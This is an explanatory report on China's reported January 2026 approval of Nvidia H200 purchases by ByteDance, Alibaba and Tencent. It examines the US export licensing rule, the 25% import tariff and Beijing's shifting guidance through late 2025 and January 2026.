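# China's January 2026 approval of Nvidia H200 purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

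## The January 2026 report and the two permissions a sale needed

On 28 January 2026 Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips by three of its largest technology companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The H200 is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022 and had created a way to export the H200 only two weeks before. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was travelling in China at the time. Only a fraction of the chips had reached mainland China by November 2026, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

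The approval drew attention because a permit for 400,000 American processors seems to conflict with Beijing's aim of replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones, known as self-reliance. Some observers concluded that Beijing now put computing power first. Others saw a rationed exception, or a gesture to Washington. The strength of these interpretations depends partly on what Reuters reported and partly on what a Chinese permit could achieve by itself, which was limited because a sale needed two permissions.

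### The report of 28 January

Reuters rewrote its story during the day, and the versions differ in important details. The earliest, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, put the approval at "several hundred thousand" chips, most of them for three large internet companies that the sources declined to name. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), a later version, named the companies and gave the figure of over 400,000, citing two of its three sources. The fullest version, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, relied mainly on four anonymous sources and also cited a fifth.

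According to the four sources, other companies had joined a queue for later approvals. Beijing was granting approvals only with conditions, which officials were still deciding. The fifth source said that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning their approvals into binding purchase orders. "Licences" here probably means the Chinese approvals, though it could also mean the American ones. It is a little odd to call terms too restrictive while they are still being decided. The fifth source may have seen a draft, or may have been describing different terms from the other four, but Reuters did not explain.

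The report's first version cited "the sources" as saying the approval came during Huang's visit, but the text The Standard carried cited only one of them. Any reading of the timing as a signal from Beijing therefore relies on a single unnamed person. Huang had landed in Shanghai the previous Friday for what Reuters called routine annual celebrations with Nvidia's staff in China, and had then gone on to Beijing and other cities.

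### The chips and their buyers

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, started out designing graphics processors for personal computers. These processors do many simple calculations at once, which AI also requires. An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over and over, and each answer requires multiplying through them again. Demand for this arithmetic made Nvidia the largest US company by market value, according to a December 2025 report by the German broadcaster DW. Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in the financial year that ended on 25 January 2026, three days before the Reuters report, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* chapter of its annual report.

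The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-centre chips, one generation behind Blackwell, which made up most of the company's data-centre revenue that year. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand* (2025) described it as nearly identical to a chip that Nvidia introduced in early 2022, apart from a pool of fast memory almost twice as large. The memory matters a lot because a processor sits idle while it waits for the model's data. In January 2026 Reuters still ranked the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

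Before the H200, the best Nvidia chip that US rules allowed into China was the H20, a weaker Hopper model that the company made for the Chinese market to fit earlier export limits. According to Reuters, the H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now required a licence too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

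ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud-computing business, and Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat. All three buyers develop AI models and offer them to very large numbers of users, so they need chips both to train the models and to answer queries. Reuters reported that Chinese internet companies were spending billions of dollars on data centres to compete with OpenAI and other American rivals. A *South China Morning Post* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC* put ByteDance's planned 2026 spending on Nvidia chips alone at roughly 100 billion yuan, or $14 billion.

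Demand was well above the January figure. *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg on 31 December, cited two people who said Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia held 700,000 in stock. If customers with approval were still not placing purchase orders a month later, those earlier orders must not have been firm commitments, and they are better evidence of how many chips the companies wanted than of how many they had agreed to buy.

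### The American permission

Chinese approval alone was not enough for a sale. Nvidia also needed an export licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which permits a company to ship a controlled chip to a named buyer. Even with a licence, China could stop the chips at customs. Nvidia had earned little from earlier licences for its H20 chip. The US granted some in August 2025, and Nvidia reported that they had brought in about $60 million by the end of its financial year.

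The United States began the process of allowing H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025, when Trump (2025) announced in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* that it would let Nvidia ship the chip to "approved customers in China", under conditions protecting national security, and that 25% would go to the US government. Trump wrote that he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively". Boak (2025), in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, reported for the Associated Press that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained off limits. The post did not specify who would pay the 25%, on what, or under which law.

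Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule, released on 13 January 2026 and effective on 15 January. Until then it had reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant could justify an exception. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 falls under both limits, as does the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD.

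Case-by-case review gives an exporter only a chance of a licence. To qualify for it, the exporter must certify that a long list of conditions is met, most of them about what happens to the chips after they arrive. The buyer may not be a military or intelligence body, or use the chips for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must screen its own customers under the know-your-customer requirement, because a company such as Alibaba rents out computing power and a forbidden user could reach the chips over the internet. Nvidia must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud customer may not pass on a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

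An independent laboratory must also test every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes and no better. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch.

Press reports simplified the US cap on H200 exports to China. *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026), a Reuters report in Virginia Business, said China could not receive more than half the number of chips sold to American customers. On that reading, the 400,000 chips in the January approval would require US sales of at least 400,000 ÷ 0.5 = 800,000 of the same chip.

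The rule limits processing performance, not the number of chips. It caps the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau at 50% of the aggregate TPP shipped to customers in the United States. Every H200 has the same TPP, so comparing H200s with H200s again gives a limit of 800,000 chips. The cap is looser than a yearly quota because US shipments are counted from the day the chip first went to American commercial customers up to the date of the licence application, so Nvidia could count everything it had already sold. The limit also grows by one H200 for every two more that go to American users. It is tighter in that only chips for use inside the United States count, which excludes American companies' data centres abroad, and sales of Blackwell chips do not count.

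The rule does not show whether Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s in the United States by January. Saif Khan, a technology official on the National Security Council under President Biden, estimated that the rule would allow about 2 million chips "like the H200" into China. If he was right, the three companies' 400,000 chips would have used a fifth of that total. But his total seems to include other models, and the cap applies to each model separately, so the limit for the H200 alone may have been lower.

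Supply looks like the tighter constraint. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could have met an order for 400,000 chips from its stock of 700,000, provided that American customers did not want them. Supplying 2 million would have required more production. Nvidia had asked TSMC, the H200's Taiwanese manufacturer, to make more, starting in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC also makes Nvidia's newer chips, so the certification about factory capacity would have applied immediately. But Nvidia aimed to start with much smaller deliveries of 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*.

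In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". More broadly, the administration, led on this issue by its AI adviser David Sacks, argued that China would have less reason to catch up with American chips if it could buy them. The Biden administration had reached the opposite conclusion because of the risk of military use. Khan doubted that Washington could enforce the know-your-customer requirement on Chinese cloud companies. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought the caps would also be hard to enforce and called the rule "a Band-Aid". These doubts have some force because many of the conditions depend on what Chinese buyers say about their own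 customers.

Sales still required a US licence after the rule of 13 January. According to Nvidia, the US government granted one in February 2026 for "small amounts" of H200s to specific customers in China, and the company had earned nothing from it by the time of its annual report late that month. So on 28 January the three firms had at most one of the two permissions they needed, and the US licence that followed covered far fewer than 400,000 chips. AsiaOne reported that the US government later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including these three.

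### The 25% payment and the value of the order

Trump had promised the US government a quarter of the proceeds without naming a mechanism. The mechanism that emerged was a tariff on chips entering the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the natural route from there to a Chinese data centre does not pass through the United States. But under the January rule, only exports from the United States get case-by-case review, while shipments from abroad still face the presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington noted in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips must also be tested in the United States. A chip going from Taiwan to China must therefore enter the United States first and incur the tariff.

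Trump imposed that tariff by proclamation on 14 January, the day after BIS released its rule. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets a duty of 25% of the value of certain advanced chips, from 15 January. It exempts chips imported for US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, or the public sector. These exemptions cover nearly every domestic use, so the duty falls mostly on chips that will be re-exported. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* summarised the measure as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, which is known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Otherwise, Nvidia might have asked for most of the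 money back. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why a charge on sales to China took the form of a duty on imports from Taiwan.

The sums are simple, as long as one remembers that the price comes from anonymous sources. Reuters reported in December that Nvidia would charge around $27,000 per H200. For the January approval that gives:

400,000 × $27,000 = $10.8 billion

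25% of $10.8 billion = $2.7 billion, or $6,750 per chip

Both totals count only 400,000 chips, although Reuters reported "more than" that number. The second total may still be too high, because the duty applies to a chip's value on entry, which may differ from the price the final buyer pays. The December price also predates the tariff. If Nvidia had passed on the whole duty, each chip would have cost $33,750 and the three companies would have paid $13.5 billion in total.

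At the December price, the order was worth $10.8 billion, about 5% of Nvidia's revenue for the year just ended. That is a large sum, but Nvidia could do without it. The total for all three buyers was less than the $14 billion that ByteDance alone planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026.

### The Chinese permission

The other permission was Beijing's. An import approval allows a Chinese company to buy a foreign chip and bring it into the country, and Chinese authorities "have the final say", according to The Standard. Under the January rule, Chinese companies could not avoid needing this approval by sending the chips to their own sites abroad. BIS kept the presumption of denial for those sites, so ByteDance could not expect a licence to send H200s to a data centre it owned in Malaysia, for example. In November 2026 BIS also began to require licences for chips bound for any data centre, regardless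 of owner, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The United States published its conditions in detail, but Beijing published no rule, list of approved buyers or criteria. China's industry and commerce ministries, Nvidia and the three companies had not answered Reuters' requests for comment when the story appeared. Reuters could not establish how many more companies would receive approval or how officials were choosing among them. For China's conditions, it could cite only earlier discussions, which included a quota of Chinese chips to go with each purchase.

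Two weeks earlier, Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson of the Chinese embassy in Washington, had responded to the American rule by telling Reuters that China favoured "mutual benefit and win-win results" and opposed "blocking and restricting China". In the remarks that Virginia Business printed, Liu did not indicate whether Beijing would allow the H200 into China.

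## What Beijing's position had been before the approval

Chinese officials spent the six months before the January approval steering companies away from Nvidia's chips, almost entirely in private. In public, they summoned Nvidia over security, found that it had broken antitrust law and gave a few evasive answers at press conferences. Accounts of what they told companies about buying chips come from anonymous sources and sometimes disagree. Any judgment about how far Beijing's position shifted in January 2026 therefore depends partly on journalists' reconstruction of its earlier position.

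### The H20 and the security complaints

In 2025, Washington stopped Nvidia's sales to China before Beijing did. In April it imposed a licence requirement on the H20, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China, according to a stock-market filing by Nvidia (2025). The company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth, it reported in May 2025. In July, after Huang had visited both capitals, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

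In a July interview with CNBC, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials found the remarks "insulting" and looked for ways to discourage purchases, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

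China's public complaint was about security. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let someone track a chip or switch it off remotely. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips, as well as unnamed American AI experts who, it said, considered the technology mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. The CAC published no technical evidence with its statement, but two members of Congress had in fact introduced a bill in May to require "security mechanisms" on high-end chips.

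Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translated the statement, noted that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and that a company can be fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the violations in question. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The CAC did not announce a review of Nvidia.

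In private, officials went further, but reports differ on how far. Al Jazeera's *China raises concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips with local firms*, based on Reuters reporting from August, described officials asking Tencent, ByteDance and others why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy Chinese ones. Its sources said nobody had ordered the companies to stop buying Nvidia's. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described written notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases altogether.

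The Financial Times account partly reconciles these reports because it attributes the instructions to several agencies, and companies that had heard from different agencies could truthfully have given reporters different answers. The CAC told large companies to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reinforced the CAC's message in talks with company leaders, according to Notebookcheck.

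According to one of Reuters' sources, Nvidia was also asking Chinese customers for documents to submit to the US government, and Chinese officials feared that these could contain sensitive information, including client data. The US rule of January 2026 required much more disclosure of this kind, so an official who objected to the H20 paperwork had more reason to object to the H200 paperwork.

### The September instruction

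On 15 September the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that Nvidia had violated the anti-monopoly law and the conditions of a 2020 decision on its purchase of Mellanox Technologies, a networking company. The regulator would investigate further, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). This was the second official action against Nvidia in two months. Like the summons, it concerned Nvidia's conduct and did not ban purchases of its chips.

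The press reported the purchase ban two days later. According to the Financial Times story *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025), the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had tailored to the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips.

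The order was about the RTX Pro 6000D, although people often remember it as a ban on all Nvidia AI chips. The first version of the newspaper's report did say "all", but the newspaper removed the word the same day, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Bloomberg's own sources also described the narrower order in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In practice it was nearly as damaging as a full ban, because officials had already discouraged the H20 and Nvidia had nothing else it could sell in China in large volumes. Huang later said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from a peak of 95% to zero.

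This time the reported reason was the quality of Chinese chips. Regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which design AI processors, to compare their products with Nvidia's China models. The regulators concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better, according to one of Wu and colleagues' sources. A reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm the order at a press conference on 18 September, a day after the story appeared. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, referred the question to the "competent authorities" and added that China opposed "discriminatory measures" in trade and technology, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2025* (2025).

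The regulators' comparison covered only the weakened chips that Washington then allowed into China, not the H200, which no Chinese company could legally import at the time. If the rule was to buy Chinese chips wherever they were good enough, it excluded the RTX Pro 6000D but could still allow a much better chip, and the January approval would not have broken it. There is some evidence against this reading. An industry insider told the Financial Times of a "top-level consensus" that domestic supply would meet demand without Nvidia, and the NDRC's summer guidance had reportedly covered every Nvidia chip. But both predate any American offer of the H200, and I would not rely heavily on one insider's description of what the leadership thought.

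### December 2025: the American offer and Beijing's silence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters on 3 December 2025 that he was unsure whether China would accept the more capable H200. He was speaking after meeting Trump about export controls, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025).

Trump announced the change of policy five days later and wrote that Xi had "responded positively". The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would allow the purchases and whether the two leaders had discussed them. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied, "We have noticed the reports," and then spoke of mutual benefit through cooperation. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2025* (2025), contains no answer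 to either question, so Trump remains the source for the claim that Xi responded positively.

Regulators were privately discussing limited access. Two people told the Financial Times that buyers would probably have to apply for each purchase and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025). Officials had made no final decision. Trivium, a research firm, thought Beijing was unlikely to allow large-scale H200 imports.

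On 10 December officials called Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others to emergency meetings and asked how many H200s they needed. Liu first reported the meetings for The Information in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*, and wrote that China had no alternative to the H200. The NDRC and MIIT convened the meetings, according to Law's *Chinese Authorities Hold Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies* (2025). The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light* reported that the officials promised a decision soon.

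Two days later David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips". Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) noted that Sacks was citing news reports. Reports from that week described officials as still collecting demand figures, which did not amount to a rejection.

### January 2026: five reports in just over two weeks

At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in early January, Huang described Chinese demand as "very high" and said that purchase orders would imply Beijing's approval, according to Nusca (2026) in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*. Nvidia executives indicated that week that they had not spoken directly to Beijing about approval.

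On 7 January The Information reported that Beijing had told some technology companies to pause their H200 orders. Officials were reviewing the import conditions and wanted to prevent stockpiling in the meantime, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They were also considering a quota for domestic chips.

A day later, Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q* reported that China planned to approve some imports that quarter for "select commercial use". Officials would bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises on security grounds, but would review applications from these bodies individually. China had placed similar restrictions on Apple devices and Micron's chips.

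The exclusions were hard to apply to Alibaba, a private company that also rents computing power to state firms and government agencies. Bloomberg could not establish what Beijing would count as critical infrastructure. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia it was interested in more than 200,000 H200s. Together, that matched the more than 400,000 that Reuters later reported for three companies.

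The reports of 7 and 8 January are compatible, since a government that intends to approve some purchases may well freeze orders while it writes the conditions. The following week's news is much harder to reconcile with that plan.

On Tuesday 13 January officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter China. Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* attributed both instructions to people with knowledge of them, one of whom said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", though this might change. The Information separately reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and one of Reuters' sources also mentioned exemptions for research and universities.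 The tightening is one of the better-supported steps in the sequence because two news organisations gave similar accounts of it.

The meetings took place on the Tuesday that Washington released its H200 rule, but probably before the release rather than in response to it, since office hours in Beijing end before dawn in Washington. The officials gave the companies no reasons and did not indicate whether the ban was formal or temporary. Reuters could not tell whether it applied to existing orders. Customs, MIIT and the NDRC had not responded to its questions when the story appeared.

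On 16 January the Financial Times, citing only two sources, reported that suppliers of H200 parts had paused production after the customs block. According to a summary by Reuters, which could not immediately verify the story, the suppliers had been working around the clock to prepare for shipments as early as March, and Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China. If the report is right, the suppliers took the block seriously, because pausing production is costly.

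A week later the guidance changed again. On 23 January, Bloomberg reported in *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, carried by Advisor Perspectives, that regulators had recently given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare H200 orders. The companies could now discuss details such as the quantities they required, but they did not yet have permission to import the chips. Beijing still intended to encourage purchases of Chinese chips as a condition. Bloomberg acknowledged that its report conflicted with recent reports of a block. The Commerce Ministry did not respond to its request for comment.

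### Indecision, bargaining or deliberate ambiguity

Within about two weeks, companies had reportedly heard that they should pause, that they should buy only in special cases, and that they could prepare large orders. These shifts may partly reflect differences in sourcing. Bloomberg published both of the encouraging January stories, while The Information published the pause and the special-cases guidance, and each outlet's sources may have seen only part of the discussion. Sourcing is unlikely to explain all of the shifts, because Reuters also reported the mid-January restrictions. But the change of direction may have been less abrupt than the headlines suggest, since Bloomberg's 23 January story described Beijing as moving ahead with plans to approve shipments.

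The events of 2025 make bargaining between agencies plausible. The CAC objected to the H20 on security grounds and wanted a halt during a review, whereas the NDRC, whose long-standing concern was self-reliance, reportedly asked companies to avoid Nvidia altogether. If a similar disagreement lay behind the changes in January, different agencies would probably have issued the permissive and restrictive messages. The available reports are not specific enough to check this, because they identify customs as the source of the import block but attribute the guidance to companies only to "officials" or "regulators". The Financial Times also described the agencies as coordinating in the summer of 2025, even though their instructions differed in scope.

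There is better evidence for deliberate ambiguity. Officials told companies to buy only when "necessary" without defining the word. The Decoder thought this was probably intentional, since it let Beijing loosen the restrictions later if Chinese AI models fell behind. Because the guidance was unpublished, officials could also extend permission from university laboratories to the country's largest internet companies without withdrawing a public rule. The vagueness explains how they could change course so easily, but not why they did so within ten days, after a block that had reportedly halted production.

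Indecision over the terms best fits the sequence of events. In December officials were still asking companies how many chips they needed, and in early January they were reviewing import conditions. The wording on 13 January was severe, but one source acknowledged that it might change. The requirement that buyers get individual permission and give a reason for choosing Nvidia stayed fairly constant, and the Financial Times had described such a system on 9 December. The number of buyers who would qualify kept changing. Reuters also suggested that Beijing was using the restrictions as leverage in talks with Washington, which could have contributed to those changes.

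The size of the shift in late January therefore depends heavily on the starting date used for comparison. The approval for more than 400,000 chips sharply reversed the customs block of the previous fortnight. But it was roughly what officials had been planning, according to Bloomberg's report of 8 January, for private companies that already wanted the chips. By 23 January, five days before the Reuters report, the three firms already had permission to prepare their orders.

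## The view that Beijing put computing power before self-reliance

In The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*, Reuters called the approval a "shift in position" and wrote that Beijing seemed to be "prioritizing the needs" of large internet companies that compete with OpenAI. Five days earlier, Bloomberg had drawn the same conclusion from the permission to prepare orders, in a story carried by Advisor Perspectives. An unnamed expert in Taiwan thought Chinese technology companies' "extreme hunger for high-quality computing power" was taking priority, according to Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026).

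In the German research institute MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, senior analyst Wendy Chang called the purchases a "reality check" for China's "AI chip ambitions". She argued that the country's top AI companies "still need Nvidia chips to keep pace", despite its claims of progress with its own chips.

They argued that Beijing had put computing power ahead of self-reliance in an important case because the two conflicted and Chinese leaders needed computing power sooner. None of them thought that Beijing had abandoned self-reliance.

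### The argument and its Chinese supporters

The argument is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent needed Nvidia chips to compete in AI with US laboratories, which can buy Nvidia's newest models. Chinese companies, mostly the big internet groups, reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, and Chinese manufacturers could not meet that demand with chips of similar quality. Keeping the H200 out would therefore have held back China's leading AI developers, so the state let them buy it and accepted some harm to Chinese chipmakers.

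The step about supply is well supported. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, judged in December that the H200 was better than any Chinese AI chip. It also found that Chinese designers were short of factory capacity for advanced chips and of the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and could not easily get more of either. It still expected Chinese chips to take half of the home market in 2026, but it also expected China's cloud companies to buy H200s "aggressively" if sales went ahead.

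Before Beijing made its decision, the Chinese business publisher Caixin asked in a commentary, *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), whether the H200 would help or hinder the country's technological ambitions. Imports could speed up Chinese AI but slow the development of Chinese chips and the software written for them.

In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, surveyed the wider debate. They wrote that the Chinese case for buying was that the country had enough ideas and engineers but was held back by a lack of computing power. They cited a July 2025 interview in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, which included an acknowledgement that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not train models with a trillion parameters. Wang and Delach call this chip the H200, but it was almost certainly the H20. They also cited the Securities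 Times, a financial newspaper, which reported that chips such as the H200 still had the advantage in heavy training work. Yet they concluded that much of the most authoritative commentary treated dependence on American technology as the greater danger. If the approval did put computing power first, it went against much of what the official press had been printing.

MERICS also cited Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. According to Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026), Wei told the state-run Global Times that importing advanced chips could ease "some demand pressure" in the short term. He said this even though his industry stood to lose sales. Trivium China (2026) understood Wei to support imports and described him as highly influential, but Yang and Li reported in *China semiconductor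 leaders urge caution on Nvidia H200 deals* that he had warned companies to be careful about ordering.

Parts of the interview support each account. Wei welcomed trade that met both governments' rules, but wondered whether Washington was trying to make China lower its guard. He said the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better".

His remarks are weaker evidence about the January approval than they first appear. Wei is not a government official, as Asia Times pointed out, and he spoke before both the customs block and the approval. He singled out uses in scientific research, healthcare and smart cities. These are closer to the exemptions for research and universities that sources described the following week than to the approval of 400,000 chips for three internet companies.

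### What the firms planned to spend, and what they lacked

The buyers' own statements are better evidence of need. ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026, including around 85 billion yuan for AI processors, according to a Financial Times report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). American technology companies together spent more than $300 billion on data centres in 2025. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, which summarises the same report, put ByteDance's test order at 20,000 H200s. ByteDance later told Nvidia it was interested in ten times as many. Its spending could rise significantly if it could buy the chip freely, which may explain why the South China Morning Post gave a higher figure for processors, 100 billion yuan, on the assumption that China would allow H200 sales.

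Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan over three years. In November 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that this "might be on the small side", because the company could not install servers as fast as customers ordered computing power. He said that when chips were scarce, training Alibaba's own models came first. But MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) shows that Wu blamed a worldwide shortage of components, from memory to processors, which he expected to last two or three years. He did not blame export controls or Beijing. This weakens the argument only slightly, because an executive of a Chinese company has good reason not to criticise Beijing's import policy in public, and because Nvidia had already built some 700,000 H200s, which the component shortage could not delay.

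The shortage at Alibaba continued. In May 2026 Wu said that not a "single card on our servers" was idle, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns*. KrASIA's *Alibaba's AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline* reported that the company also expected to exceed its 380 billion yuan plan. Its capital spending then rose from $3.9 billion in the first quarter of the year to $10 billion in a later one, according to The Stack's *Alibaba's profit takes a hit as data centre bill spikes*. Alibaba clearly wanted more computing power, but it spent this money while very few H200s were reaching mainland China, so the H200 was not its only way of getting it.

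Tencent's case is more mixed. Its president, Martin Lau, said in November 2025 that its cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage of AI chips, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. Tencent's capital spending that quarter was 13 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier, and the company expected to miss its target for the year. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) linked the lower spending to the shortage in its headline. But when analysts asked whether the shortage threatened Tencent's AI work, Lau replied that the company had enough processors for internal use, Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. Tencent was giving up income from renting chips to others to protect its own models. Lau's reply makes it hard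 to argue that Beijing had to rescue Tencent's model development.

### How much weight the two million orders can bear

Reported orders for more than two million H200s suggest overwhelming demand. Buyers also found the price attractive, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. A module of eight H200s would cost about 1.5 million yuan, only a quarter more than a module of the much weaker H20s had cost. The same H200 module cost more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market, where companies could get the chips without official approval, so some buyers were already willing to pay more for a less certain supply.

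The total is still hard to take literally. At Nvidia's reported price it comes to:

2,000,000 × $27,000 = $54 billion

ByteDance planned $23 billion of capital spending for 2026. An analyst on Alibaba's call put the company's spending over the previous four quarters at 120 billion yuan, or about $17 billion, and Tencent spent $10.7 billion in 2024. Together that is about $51 billion a year, which also had to cover buildings, networks and other chips. The big internet groups placed most of the orders, and they probably asked for more than they expected to get, as buyers often do when a product is scarce.

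The argument holds even if the reported orders greatly overstated demand, because a quarter of them would still be 500,000 chips. For the first few months, Nvidia's deliveries would probably have limited the three firms more than the size of the January approval did, though the approval may seem small for a government that was putting computing power first. It covered 400,000 chips, about a fifth of the reported orders, but that was more than half of Nvidia's stock and at least five times what the company hoped to deliver by mid-February.

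### Why the choice of buyers matters

Other Chinese organisations besides ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also wanted H200s. In July 2025 a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, sought 48 servers containing 384 of the chips, Reuters reported. Beijing reportedly started with three large private companies, although it could have started with buyers like the Binhai company if it had mainly wanted to equip public data centres or government projects. MERICS observed that smaller companies, whose needs were less acute, were being drawn towards Chinese chips instead.

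The choice of buyers also made the approval worse for Chinese chipmakers. Large internet companies place the biggest orders, and their engineers can do the most to find and fix problems in a new chip's software. A government that cared only about building up Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have approved small buyers first and reserved the largest customers for domestic chipmakers.

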